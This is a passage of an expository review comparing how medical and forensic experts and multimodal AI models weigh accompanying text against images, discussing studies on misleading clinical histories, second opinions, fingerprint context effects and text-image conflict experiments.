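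Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993) tested the effect of misleading clinical histories. Four radiologists read 50 ambiguous chest X-rays of children, some of whom had bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. The radiologists reported significantly more signs of disease on normal films when the history suggested bronchiolitis. On films that did show bronchiolitis, the history made no significant difference, even when it was falsely reassuring. In the text of their review, Castillo and colleagues list this experiment among those in which accuracy improved, but their table shows a higher false-positive rate and slightly worse overall performance.

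Real requests can also mislead radiologists. Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000) first showed radiologists CT scans with only the patient's name, age and sex, and then gave them the original request. The radiologists changed 19 reports. Ten became more accurate, but at least three became less accurate because the request contained incorrect information.

An earlier report can also influence how a radiologist interprets a new image, which *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* calls alliterative bias, or satisfaction of report. To illustrate how readers can rely too much on an earlier report, the review *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 43-year-old woman whose 2015 mammogram showed calcium deposits that the radiologist judged benign. In 2020, a different radiologist noticed that the deposits had slowly increased and looked suspicious, and a biopsy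 found ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. Overreliance on the earlier report may have delayed the diagnosis, but a single case picked in hindsight can't show that someone without that report would have caught the cancer sooner.

A reader can also stop searching once she has an answer. Radiologists call this premature closure when she accepts her first impression without checking it, and framing bias when she considers only what is suggested in the referral. Two studies in the review by Castillo and colleagues show how strongly the question on the request affects the report. Aubin and colleagues asked six readers to report on 79 MRI scans of the neck. None of the reports described the vertebral arteries when the request gave only the symptoms, but all did when it included a question about them. Cohen and Ellett looked at children's X-rays that showed a feeding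 tube. Radiologists gave the tube's position in 134 of 141 reports when this was requested and in 4 of 13 when it wasn't.

The radiologists may have seen the arteries and tubes and thought them not worth mentioning, so these results show more about what radiologists report than what they see. Neither study tested whether finding what the request mentions makes a radiologist miss a second, unexpected abnormality. That would be worse, because the doctor who wrote the request wouldn't know to ask about it.

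### Second opinions on skin biopsies

The best evidence on how a colleague's diagnosis affects an expert comes from a randomised trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi, Barnhill and colleagues, 2022). In the trial, 149 dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease under a microscope, each read 18 slides of moles and melanomas, then read the same slides again at least a year later. In the second round, they saw another dermatopathologist's real diagnosis for a random subset of the slides. That diagnosis was always either more severe or less severe than their own first one. For the other slides, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available. The participants didn't know they had seen the slides before, according to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*.

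Dermatopathologists who saw an earlier diagnosis more severe than their own were 1.52 times as likely to make theirs more severe as those who saw no earlier diagnosis. When the earlier diagnosis was less severe, they were 1.38 times as likely to make theirs less severe. The trends were similar among participants who had said earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, a group The Hospitalist (2022) puts at 31% of participants. Asking experts how much weight they give to text is therefore a poor substitute for measuring it.

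The colleague's diagnosis always differed from the participant's first diagnosis, so it was wrong whenever the first was correct. These cases closely resemble the conflict cases that researchers use with models. According to The Hospitalist, dermatopathologists whose first diagnosis was correct were 1.96 times as likely to change to a more severe diagnosis when the colleague's was more severe, and 1.37 times as likely to change to a less severe one when the colleague's was less severe.

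Experts also change their minds without prompting. A relative risk of 1.96 implies that about half of the upward moves (1/1.96) would have happened anyway on a second look. For the downward moves, the share is nearly three quarters. If the researchers had only counted how many diagnoses changed, they would have attributed much ordinary inconsistency to the text.

The trial suggests that doctors should give second opinions without seeing the first, as its researchers recommend when the aim is an independent opinion. But Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, found no loss of accuracy from seeing earlier opinions. They compared three ways of diagnosing 100 biopsies, using an expert panel's diagnosis as the reference standard. When three dermatopathologists read a case, the final diagnosis was the one at least two of them gave,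 or the middle one if all three differed.

| Method | Correct diagnoses | All three readers agreed | All three agreed, among incorrect final diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 65.3% | – | – |
| Three readers, none of whom saw the others' opinions | 69.2% | 49.9% | 19.0% |
| Three readers, each of whom saw the earlier opinions | 69.9% | 59.8% | 29.9% |

These results are compatible with the trial. Elmore and colleagues showed participants only diagnoses that disagreed with their own, so a participant who was right always saw a wrong one. In ordinary second opinions, the first diagnosis is often right, so seeing it can correct the second reader as well as mislead her. Kerr and colleagues probably found no difference because these two effects roughly cancelled out. Experiments that give models someone else's note have the same limitation as the trial.

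When the final diagnosis was wrong, all three readers had agreed on it in 30% of cases if they saw earlier opinions, compared with 19% if they read independently. Third readers were also 0.56 points more confident on a six-point scale when they agreed with both colleagues. Such agreement can falsely reassure a surgeon, who will reasonably take three matching diagnoses as strong evidence even if the second and third readers partly followed the first.

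For the same reason, more agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy. *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis* reports that pathologists agreed completely on 36 of 99 moles and melanomas without clinical information, and on 51 with it. The information may have helped them find the right diagnosis, or it may just have led them to the same one.

### Fingerprints and sequential unmasking

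Fingerprint examiners decide whether a print from a crime scene matches a suspect's. Unlike radiologists, they should usually ignore the rest of the case. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) tested whether they can. The five examiners in the study had an average of 17 years' experience and had agreed to be tested sometime within a year, without knowing when. For each examiner, the researchers retrieved a pair of prints that the same examiner had called a clear match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

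A colleague then gave each examiner the old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case, a mistake that led to the arrest of an innocent man. The examiners were told to ignore this and judge only the prints. One still called the prints a match, three called them a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Four out of five is a striking result, but with only five examiners, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would change their answer runs from about 28% to 99%. There was also no control group that saw the old prints again without the story, so we don't know how many would have changed their answers anyway. Dror and colleagues argue that if they had tested ten times as many examiners and none of the others had changed their answers, roughly one in ten would still have been susceptible. That is enough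 to worry a court, but it is little help in estimating how strong the effect is. The story was also unusually strong, since examiners are rarely told that the prints in a case come from a famous misidentification.

An ideal observer in the examiners' position might also have said that the prints came from different people. A trusted colleague had told them, in effect, that the answer was already known, which is much stronger evidence than an ordinary referral note. But the examiners were wrong to let this affect a judgement that was supposed to rest on the prints alone. A court combines that judgement with the other evidence, so if the examiner has already taken the other evidence into account, the court counts it twice, as the doctor in the pneumonia example did with the history.

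Context has more influence when the image is unclear. In earlier experiments by the same group, emotional material about the crime made students more likely to call two prints a match when the prints were ambiguous, but it had little effect when the prints were clear.

In a larger experiment, published in 2009, context instead made fingerprint specialists more cautious. The task was verification, in which one examiner checks another's conclusion. Some specialists saw no context, some saw a report that prompted a conclusion, and some believed that they were checking the work of an internationally recognised expert. Those given context reached fewer definite conclusions and fewer wrong ones than the control group, and were especially reluctant to declare a match. They seem to have required more evidence before deciding. Context affected laypeople more than specialists, which suggests that training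 offers some protection, though not enough to make the judgement independent of the text.

Forensic scientists have proposed sequential unmasking as a remedy. The examiner first studies the crime-scene print alone and records its usable features. She sees the suspect's print only after that. She gets other information about the case last, and only if she needs it. She can change her conclusion at each stage, but she must keep the earlier version and record the change, so that reviewers can tell what she saw in the print before she knew whom the police suspected.

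Most of the dermatopathologists whom Kerr and colleagues surveyed said that when they give a second opinion, they look at the slides before reading the first opinion, but read it before settling on their own. Unless they write down their first impression, nobody can tell how much the first opinion changed it. Kerr and colleagues suggest that the second doctor read the slides blind, then discuss any disagreement with the first doctor. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist, warned in an interview with The Hospitalist that the first report sometimes contains critical information and that doctors should decide case by case whether to read it.

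Radiologists would lose some of the benefit of a patient's history if they applied sequential unmasking to everything they read. In the experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, a history helped readers significantly only if they had it before they looked at the film. Going back to the film after reading the history might recover some of that benefit, but it would take extra time. A sensible compromise would be to give radiologists the site of the pain at the start, so they know where to search, and hold back the colleague's diagnosis until they have recorded their own.

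### What kind of standard experts provide

Experts use the text, usually gain from it and sometimes follow it when it is wrong. To judge whether models follow wrong text too often, we need to know how often experts do so on comparable cases. Lee and colleagues found that models gave up 78% of their correct answers after a misleading preliminary note on a chest X-ray. No study of experts gives a matching figure. The dermatopathology trial comes closest, but its relative risk of 1.96 can't be converted into a percentage without knowing how often experts who saw no other opinion changed a correct diagnosis to a more severe one. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) reports that 47% gave an incorrect diagnosis in the second round after a correct one in the first, but it gives no comparable figure for the control condition, so these errors can't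 be attributed to the text alone.

The comparison would also need to account for how plausible the text was. The dermatopathologists saw real diagnoses of the same slides, many of them probably near misses on difficult cases, whereas Lee and colleagues deliberately wrote incorrect notes. An expert who followed 30% of plausible mistakes might follow far fewer crude ones, so a model could look worse than experts just because the two were tested on different kinds of mistakes.

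Experts also can't supply one fixed standard, because their answers depend on what they have read and when. Two equally skilled pathologists may disagree about the same slide if only one of them has seen a colleague's diagnosis. A benchmark based on experts' answers should therefore record which text the experts had and whether they read it before or after looking at the image. Even then, a model that relied on text exactly as the dermatopathologists did would also be about twice as likely to upgrade a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong, more severe one.

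## Comparisons of models and clinicians on the same cases

The simplest way to find out whether models use text as doctors do is to test both on the same cases, with the image alone, the text alone and the two together. Researchers have often tested models this way, but they rarely show doctors more than one version of a case, so most comparisons include only a single accuracy figure for doctors.

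### Longer questions, better models

Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, used 945 cases from the Image Challenge, an online quiz run by the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Each case has an image, a question and five possible answers, so random guessing would score 20%. Some questions only ask for the diagnosis and others add a short history, so they range from 4 to 128 words. GPT-4V Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered 63% of the cases correctly with image and text, 48% with the text alone and 37% with the image alone. People who took the quiz saw both image and text and averaged 49%.

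The text-only figure is probably a little low because the researchers counted refusals as errors. The model often refused to answer without the image when a question contained nothing about the patient, whereas a guess would have been right a fifth of the time.

The researchers then sorted the cases into ten groups by question length. On the shortest questions, GPT-4V with both text and image did no better than with the image alone, and worse than the human respondents. On the longest, it did no better than with the text alone, but much better than the respondents. Its accuracy rose by about 10% of the previous value with each step up in length, which compounds to a roughly 2.4-fold increase across the ten groups. Three other models, Llama-3.2-90B, Gemini Pro 1.0 and LLaVA-Med, had similar relative gains of 9–12% per step, although their overall accuracy ranged from 31% to 58%.

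The comparison of 63% with 49% therefore mostly reflects the mix of short and long questions in the quiz. NEJM has written longer questions in recent years, and GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 54% on cases published before 2018 to 79% on those published from 2018 to April 2023. It scored 89% on the 35 cases published after its training ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the rise. In another evaluation, which Buckley and colleagues cite, GPT-4 scored 88.7% on only the 348 most recent cases. Readers who saw only that score would greatly overestimate the model's ability to interpret images, since accuracy from images alone was 37%.

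With enough text, images stopped helping GPT-4V. The same researchers gave it 69 of NEJM's clinicopathological conferences, which are long, difficult case records that an expert works through in print. A physician on the team checked whether the model's list of possible diagnoses included the final one. Adding the images to the text either made no difference or made the list worse. Records like these often describe in words what the scans show, which could explain why the images didn't help, but not why they sometimes made the list worse.

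An earlier study, *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, had a similar result. GPT-4V answered 76 of 98 clinical questions correctly from the text alone, and adding the images did not improve its accuracy.

### Did people gain nothing from the text?

Buckley and colleagues report that the models did better on questions with more text, but the human respondents did not. If that were true of doctors in general, it would be the clearest known difference between how models and experts use text and images. The evidence is weak, however, because the study compared short questions about some images with long questions about others, and nobody saw the same image both with and without the patient's history.

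Long histories could help doctors without raising their scores if the editors wrote them mainly for harder images. For example, if a long history added 20 percentage points to doctors' accuracy but came with an image that was 20 points harder, doctors would score the same on short and long questions. The harder images would have little effect on a model that gets little from images, so its accuracy would still rise with longer text. Editors who want a quiz that is hard but answerable have a reason to choose cases this way. The respondents' average also stayed between 49% and 51% in all three publication periods while the questions grew longer, as one would expect if the editors were keeping the difficulty steady, though this doesn't prove that they were.

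Studies that vary the text within a case mostly find that experts benefit from it, as in the review by Loy and Irwig. Buckley and colleagues cite that review when discussing how clinicians use text to improve their diagnoses. It is reasonable to conclude that their own data can't show whether the text helped the respondents. NEJM could easily test this by hiding the history from a random half of its visitors, since the median question drew about 90,000 answers.

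It is also unclear who the visitors are. An ophthalmology study presented at the *2025 AMA Research Challenge* calls them "medically literate readers". *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, which tested models on 272 of the cases, calls them physicians and reports more than 16 million of them. But that figure is the number of answers, so one person who answered every case would be counted 272 times. The tallies don't show how many respondents were students, how many were specialists in the relevant field, or how many read the whole question before answering. Their average of 49% is therefore very weak evidence of how well a dermatologist would diagnose a rash.

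The ophthalmology study scored people both by the average respondent and by the most popular answer, and the two scores can differ widely. In one of the NEJM cases, 79% of respondents recognised a sunken breastbone, so the average respondent scored 0.79 and the most popular answer scored 1. In another, 25% recognised leprosy and 29% chose ringworm, so the average respondent scored 0.25 and the most popular answer scored 0. A model can therefore score higher than the average visitor to the website but lower than the visitors' most popular answer.

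The paper on 272 cases also reports that models and physicians seldom agreed, and takes this as a sign that models reason in a fundamentally different way. But low agreement largely results from a gap in accuracy. If a model is right on 90% of cases and a person on 50%, they can give the same answer on at most 60% of them, however similar their reasoning. To learn anything about reasoning, one would have to test whether they err on the same cases more or less often than expected from the gap in accuracy.

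### A colleague's wrong suggestion

Buckley and colleagues also tested GPT-4V with misleading text. To each of the 348 cases that the model had answered correctly from the image alone, they added a sentence saying that an esteemed colleague had taken a history and thought the symptoms closely matched a different disease on the list, repeating the test for each of the four wrong answers. The model kept the correct answer 27% of the time, adopted the colleague's suggestion 68% of the time and chose another answer 5% of the time. When they replaced the sentence with an invented patient history that strongly suggested the wrong disease, the model kept the correct answer only 7% of the time.

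One chest X-ray came from a young man after a car accident. Most quiz respondents correctly identified a collapsed lung. GPT-4V accepted each of four wrong diagnoses when the prompt suggested it. It reported a widened shadow in the middle of the chest when the suggestion was a torn aorta, a disrupted left diaphragm when it was a ruptured diaphragm, and irregular vertebrae when it was broken vertebrae. Only the answer for a ruptured heart acknowledged that the film showed no classic signs, but it accepted the diagnosis based on the history because X-rays often miss the condition. That answer was also wrong, but it at least made clear that it relied on the history because the film was inconclusive. In the other three answers, the text seems to have changed what the model reported seeing.

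GPT-4V could sometimes reject wrong suggestions when the image was distinctive. Shown a large, dark, hairy patch of skin, it rejected all four wrong suggestions and explained each time why the patch looked more like a Becker's nevus, a harmless birthmark.

The drop from 100% to 27% exaggerates the effect of the text. The starting figure is 100% only because the researchers chose cases the model had just got right, and with five options some of those answers were lucky guesses. As a crude estimate, suppose the model recognised some images and guessed at random on the rest. To score 37%, it would have to recognise about 200 of the 945 cases (21%) and guess about 150 more correctly. Asked again without the misleading text, it would make new guesses and get about 66% of the 348 cases it first got right. Real guesses are less random and might repeat, but Buckley and colleagues found that GPT-4V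 often switched between two answers when they reran a case. A fall from about 66% to 27% is still large. The dermatopathology trial avoided this problem by having participants reread some slides without a second opinion. Here, the researchers could have rerun the cases with a neutral sentence instead of the misleading text.

The model had some reason to follow the text, because the colleague's sentence described the patient's symptoms, which are new evidence and not a second reading of the image. GPT-4V was right 48% of the time from text and 37% from images. If its errors are spread evenly over the other options and the two sources err independently, then in a conflict the text's answer is about 1.6 times as likely to be right as the image's. An ideal observer that read images no better than GPT-4V would therefore follow the text in a typical conflict. But the model could answer these cases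 from the image alone, so their images were probably clearer than most. An ideal observer would have detected the greater clarity in at least some of these cases, as the model did with the birthmark.

The experiment did not test how people respond to the misleading sentences. A tired resident who hears that a senior colleague suspects a torn aorta might well see a widened shadow too, but the experiment doesn't show whether this would happen in 10% of cases or 60%.

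### Adding the image instead of the text

*Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis* (Agbareia, Omar and colleagues, 2024) varied the image, but not the text, for both physicians and models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and three primary care physicians were scored on how many of 120 cases they diagnosed correctly, first from the history alone and then from the history with the image. Each case had four possible diagnoses. A hundred of the images came from OPENi, a public collection, and 20 from recent NEJM quizzes. Two doctors wrote the cases and tried to keep obvious clues out of the text so that the image would matter.

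According to the paper's summary, the physicians' score rose from 39.5% to 78.8% with the images, and GPT-4o's rose from 70.8% to 84.5%. The 78.8% can't be right, because the physicians scored 70.7% and 71.7% on the two sets of cases, and an average must lie between those figures. The last column below averages the two sets, weighted by their number of cases.

| Reader | 100 OPENi cases, text → text and image | 20 NEJM cases, text → text and image | All 120 cases, recalculated |
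|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% → 89% | 50% → 70% | 70.8% → 85.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% → 77% | 55% → 35% | 62.5% → 70.0% |
| Physicians (mean) | 42.3% → 70.7% | 36.7% → 71.7% | 41.4% → 70.9% |

Adding images raised the physicians' accuracy by 29.5 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 15. Agbareia and colleagues conclude that models don't yet extract as much from images as clinicians do. But GPT-4o started at 70.8%, so it could not have gained 29.5 points even by answering every case correctly.

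One way to allow for this is to compare the percentage by which errors fell from the text-only level once the image was added. Errors fell by 50% for the physicians and 51% for GPT-4o, so the difference vanishes. It returns if the comparison uses odds, since the odds of a correct answer rose about 3.4-fold for the physicians and about 2.5-fold for GPT-4o. Neither scale is the right one, so a conclusion that depends on the choice between them is weak.

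The ceiling effect is weaker on the NEJM cases, where GPT-4o started at 50%. The physicians gained 35 points and GPT-4o gained 20, but with only 20 cases, the physicians' advantage amounts to three correct answers. Claude went from 11 correct answers to 7 when it saw these images, and the paper reports p < 0.001 for the drop. That is impossible if Claude answered each case once, because the lowest p-value an exact test could then give is 0.125, for four answers getting worse and none getting better.

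Before either saw any images, GPT-4o picked the right diagnosis out of four 71% of the time and the physicians 41%, even though the histories were meant to reveal little about the diagnosis. GPT-4o may be better at predicting which diseases are common in which patients. The doctors who wrote the cases followed epidemiological guides to typical symptoms and had GPT-4, an older model from the same company, proofread and validate the text. This may have made the histories more textbook-like than a real patient's, which could also have helped GPT-4o. The gap was 33 points on the OPENi cases and 13 on the NEJM cases, but rarer diseases in the NEJM quiz could also explain that difference.

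One would also expect a smaller gain from images in any reader who has already learned more from the text. If GPT-4o has inferred from the history that a lump is probably a harmless keratosis, the photograph adds little, but a physician who had no idea what the lump was learns a lot from it. To find out which of them reads photographs better, the researchers would have had to show both the photographs alone.

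The study does establish that the physicians and the models differed in how much they relied on text and images. The physicians must have changed at least 29.5% of their answers, on average, after seeing the image. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in 8 of the 40 cases that the researchers examined closely, and Claude in 6. Yet GPT-4o's explanations referred to evidence in the image in 82.5% of those 40 cases, and Claude's in 77.5%. A reference to the image in a model's explanation is evidently a poor guide to whether the image determined the diagnosis.

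### When there is hardly any text

The model's advantage disappears when the text is very short and the clinicians are specialists. *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* (Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with experienced neuroradiologists on 100 brain and spine cases, mostly MRI scans. The clinical information averaged just over nine words, roughly the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The neuroradiologists named the correct diagnosis in 86.2% of cases on average. The best model, Gemini 2.0, did so in 35% of cases, and included the correct diagnosis in its top three in 52%.

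Many of the errors came from misreading the images. Models confused left with right, put abnormalities in the wrong lobe of the brain, mistook one type of MRI sequence for another and described signs that were not on the scan. Meddeb and colleagues judged that between 28% and 45% of the models' leading diagnoses could plausibly have harmed the patient, most often by delaying urgent treatment, compared with 15% for the neuroradiologists. One of the more accurate models still gave potentially harmful answers in over a third of cases, so ranking the models by accuracy would give a different order from ranking them by safety.

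Meddeb and colleagues' study differs from the NEJM study in nearly every respect, so comparing their results doesn't show that doctors rely on images while models rely on text. Meddeb and colleagues tested neuroradiologists on scans in their own field, whereas the NEJM answers came from anonymous visitors choosing among five options for anything from a rash to an X-ray. Meddeb and colleagues also kept the text fixed, so their 51-point gap shows that these models read scans badly, but not how they weighed the scan against the nine words. A model that weighed the two perfectly but read scans badly would have failed in the same way.

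Question format alone can reverse the ranking of models and clinicians. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiology board examination with many images on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76% and OpenAI's o3 scored 75%, while the average human candidate scored 72.9%. Both models are newer than Gemini 2.0, but examination questions also provide context and often a list of possible answers.

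Von der Stück and colleagues, at the university hospital in Aachen, tested seven models on 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images that two radiologists had picked because they clearly showed the decisive abnormality. The models had to name the diagnosis without any options to choose from, first from the image alone and then with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. With these details, their overall accuracy rose from 10.6% to 24.0%. *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy* (Asiri, Ishaqui and colleagues, 2026) reported larger gains in a similar test of newer models on 138 teaching cases from a medical textbook.

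| Cases | Model | Image alone | Image and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 hospital images | Gemini 2.0 | 22% | 36% |
| 180 hospital images | LLaVA-Med | 2% | 19% |
| 138 textbook cases | GPT-5 | 51% | 80% |
| 138 textbook cases | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 73% |
| 138 textbook cases | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 75% |

On the textbook cases, the three models were 20 points apart with the image alone and 8 points apart once they had the history. DeepSeek went from last place to second. The most likely explanation is that the history supplied most of the answer and all three models could read it about equally well. Neither study included a text-only condition, so their results don't show how much the images still contributed to the scores in the last column. The textbook may also have been in the models' training data.

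Besides a history, the second prompt in the Aachen study told the model whether the scan was an X-ray, CT or MRI, and asked which finding had led to the diagnosis. Models misidentified the type of scan or the part of the body in 6.8% of answers to the first prompt and 2.5% of answers to the second, and at least some of that improvement must come from being told the scan type. No radiologists read the 180 images under the two conditions. The reference diagnosis came partly from the original reports and clinical information, so the second prompt also gave the models information closer to what the hospital's radiologists had.

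These gains are larger than most that reader studies report for experts. In the foot X-ray study, for instance, a drawing of where the patient felt pain raised sensitivity by six points. But a reader that starts at about 10% gets so little from the image alone that a large gain is no sign of bias.

Von der Stück and colleagues also found correct answers that became wrong when the history was added, which is more worrying. A supplement on NEJM cases, *Possible Explanations for Diagnostic Errors After Adding Clinical Text*, lists 13. In one, an elderly patient's weakened immune system, fever and confusion seem to have suggested listeriosis, a food-borne infection, but the scan was characteristic of nocardiosis, a different infection. In another, a newborn had a soft mass that swelled when she cried. The model answered prolapsed uterus, but the image favoured hydrocolpos, a vagina distended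 with fluid. The histories were accurate, so nothing in the record would have warned anyone. The explanations are the researchers' guesses. A specialist might well have drawn the same inference from the history alone, but could then have used the scan to correct it.

### Right answers with wrong descriptions

Accuracy also doesn't show how a model reached its answer. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-4V's explanations as well as its answers. They found that it often chose the correct diagnosis while describing the image wrongly. Grading only the answers would have counted these cases as matches with the experts.

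A correct description can be just as uninformative. The text of one NEJM case described shining ultraviolet light on the patient's rash. Given only the text, GPT-4V singled out erythrasma, a bacterial skin infection, as the listed diagnosis that such light can specifically identify, because it glows coral red. Given both text and image, it described the rash in the picture as glowing coral red. It may well have seen the colour, since it also answered correctly from the image alone, but it could have inferred the same description from the text.

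The Aachen radiologists recorded whether the findings a model described would fit its diagnosis and, separately, whether it had invented a finding or misidentified the image. Gemini 2.0's descriptions fitted its diagnosis in 172 of 180 cases. With clinical context, 78 of its 180 answers contained something false about the image. At least 70 answers (39%) must therefore have described findings that fitted the diagnosis while also containing an error about the image. For ChatGPT-4o, the same calculation gives at least 55%. A doctor who checked only whether the findings fitted the diagnosis would have accepted most of these explanations.

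Context reduced such errors from 81.4% of answers to 67.4%, presumably because knowing the patient's complaint made it easier to guess what the image should show. A model that describes a fracture because the patient fell will often be right, and a radiologist who checks the description against the image cannot tell that it was a guess.

### Newer models

More recent models read medical images much better than GPT-4V did. In *Performance of multimodal large language models on image-based surgical anatomy*, Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026) removed the clinical context from 208 examination questions for first- and second-year medical students. They counted a question as correct only if a model got it right on all three attempts. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 75.5%, Gemini 2.5 59.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 41.8% and Grok 4 34.6%. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal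 Large Language Models*, five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, recognised the type of scan and the anatomy in at least 99% of 198 image questions. On questions that required interpreting the scan, the weakest model scored 68%.

If these models now get more evidence from the image, they should also follow a wrong note less often than GPT-4V did. Better scores with both inputs can't show whether they do. Gu (2025) reports that models still scored highly on NEJM and JAMA cases without the image, and gives an example in which GPT-5 guessed the correct answer without it and justified the guess with faulty reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reports that models in the study by Asadi and colleagues kept up to 99% of their accuracy on medical benchmarks without any images. A model could get much better at reading scans with little change in its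 score on such a benchmark.

Few studies compare this generation of models with people. A 2026 study in JAMA Ophthalmology compared seven models with physicians on eye questions with and without images. EyeWire News' *New study shows foundation AI models closing the gap with doctors* reports that the models had become good at interpreting written cases but still fell short of clinicians at combining text with images and tables. For chest X-rays, Lotfinia and colleagues found that only the models that used the image reached the level of radiologists. *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* tested four models, including Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 200 NEJM cases with image, text and both, and compared them with human evaluators. It reports that the quiz uses unusually good images as a limitation. The comparison could come out differently on a portable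 bedside X-ray, where the clinical note deserves more weight.

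## Experiments that set text against the image

A referral note and a film usually point to the same answer, so an ordinary test score rarely shows which one a model used. Researchers therefore create conflict cases by taking a case in which the two sources agree and changing only one of them. If the model's answer changes, the altered source probably caused it. Experts sometimes change their answers for no visible reason, as the dermatopathology trial showed, but most of these researchers turned off the randomness in the models' answers.

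These experiments measure modality reliance, not necessarily bias.

### Photographs, documents and web pages

Deng and colleagues asked ten models 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, maths figures and web pages, with three kinds of accompanying text. Matching text supported the right answer, corrupted text supported a wrong one, and irrelevant text was a random Wikipedia passage. Without the matching text, a model could do well by ignoring all text. The table shows five of the models. Text preference here is the share of answers that match the text rather than the image, excluding answers that match neither.

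| Model | Photographs, image alone: correct | Photographs, corrupted text: correct | Text preference, photographs | Text preference, documents | Text preference, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 10% | 3% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 27% | 18% | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86% | 51% | 29% | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku | 50% | 26% | 83% | 48% | 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 29% | 86% | 88% | 84% |

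Deng and colleagues call this pattern "blind faith in text", which fits LLaVA-NeXT much better than Claude Sonnet. The ratio also doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL had nearly the same text preference on photographs, but corrupted text lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8 points and Qwen2-VL's by 35. Many of Qwen2-VL's answers probably matched neither the text nor the image, and the ratio excludes such answers.

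A careful reader would follow matching text much more often than corrupted text. On photographs, Claude Haiku hardly distinguished them, following matching text in 87% of conflicts and corrupted text in 83%. Qwen2-VL did the reverse of what a careful reader would do, following matching text in 13% of conflicts and corrupted text in 29%. This may be an artefact, because Deng and colleagues counted a conflict whenever a model's text-only and image-only answers weren't identical, so "2" and "two" would count as a conflict.

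In the web page task, models had to identify a site's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML code. Phishers can plant a false brand name in the code. GPT-4o followed the false name less than 1% of the time when it conflicted with the screenshot, but accuracy for Molmo-7B, an open model, fell from 87% to 41%.

Deng and colleagues also found that models tended to follow the text when they were confident from the text alone and unsure from the image alone, and to follow the image in the opposite case. That is roughly what models should do according to the theory of combining evidence. The researchers also found that Phi3.5 followed the text more when it came before the image, which the theory does not justify.

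### Choosing a side or reporting the conflict

Deng and colleagues treated the image's answer as correct. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) say a model should report the conflict instead. This is clearly right for their puzzles. In one, a plot shows a polynomial, but the formula beside it has one different root. Nothing indicates which one is wrong, so a model that picks either is guessing.

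Pezeshkpour and colleagues built five sets of puzzles in which the text and image conflict, about connections in graphs, the shape of functions, roots of polynomials, school science and spatial relations in photographs. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that followed the image minus the percentage that followed the text, using only puzzles the model had solved when the two sources agreed. Across five models and five tasks, they report values from +56.8 points, a strong preference for the image, to −85.1 points, a strong preference for the text.

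Difficulty explained part of this range. Models mostly used the formula for polynomials of degree 1 and relied more on the plot at higher degrees. On graphs with 32 or more connections, most models relied entirely on the picture. Deng and colleagues found the strongest text preference on maths, but their text descriptions more or less gave away the answer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used formulas and tables of connections, which get harder to work through as the problem grows, while their plots marked the roots in red. In both studies, models tended to use whichever source made the answer easier to get.

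The main test didn't let models give the response the researchers considered ideal. For example, the prompt for the graph puzzles told models to use both sources and answer "True" or "False", though a few models still reported both sets of roots on the simplest polynomials. The results therefore show which source a model picks when it has to choose one, as a person given the same instructions would also have to do.

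In a follow-up, the prompts allowed the answer "Mismatch", and half the pairs were mismatched. On the graph puzzles, GPT-4o classified 68% of pairs correctly when the prompt simply offered this option, and 81% when it answered from the image in one run, answered from the text in another and compared the answers in a third. The researchers also report F1 scores, which combine missed conflicts and false alarms. Together, the accuracy and F1 scores imply that GPT-4o caught about 41% of conflicts with the simple option and raised false alarms on 5% of matching pairs. With separate runs, it caught about 79% and raised false alarms on 16%. On all three kinds of maths puzzle, Qwen2-VL-72B, a large open model, scored within five percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing.

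### Swapping text between patients

In 2025, Restrepo and colleagues produced the mismatched pneumonia example with a method they call Selective Modality Shifting, which swaps either the text or the image between patients with opposite diagnoses. They tested six open models on 10,000 chest X-rays and on 2,000 eye scans from a glaucoma dataset.

Their main measure was the negative flip rate, the share of answers that are right before a change and wrong after it. Researchers divide the number of these flips either by all cases or by only the cases the model first got right. If a model gets 80 of 100 cases right and a swap makes 40 of those wrong, the rate is 40% by the first method and 50% by the second. The 2025 study divides by all cases. Swapping the text of chest films gave Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5 rates above 60%, while swapping the images had little effect.

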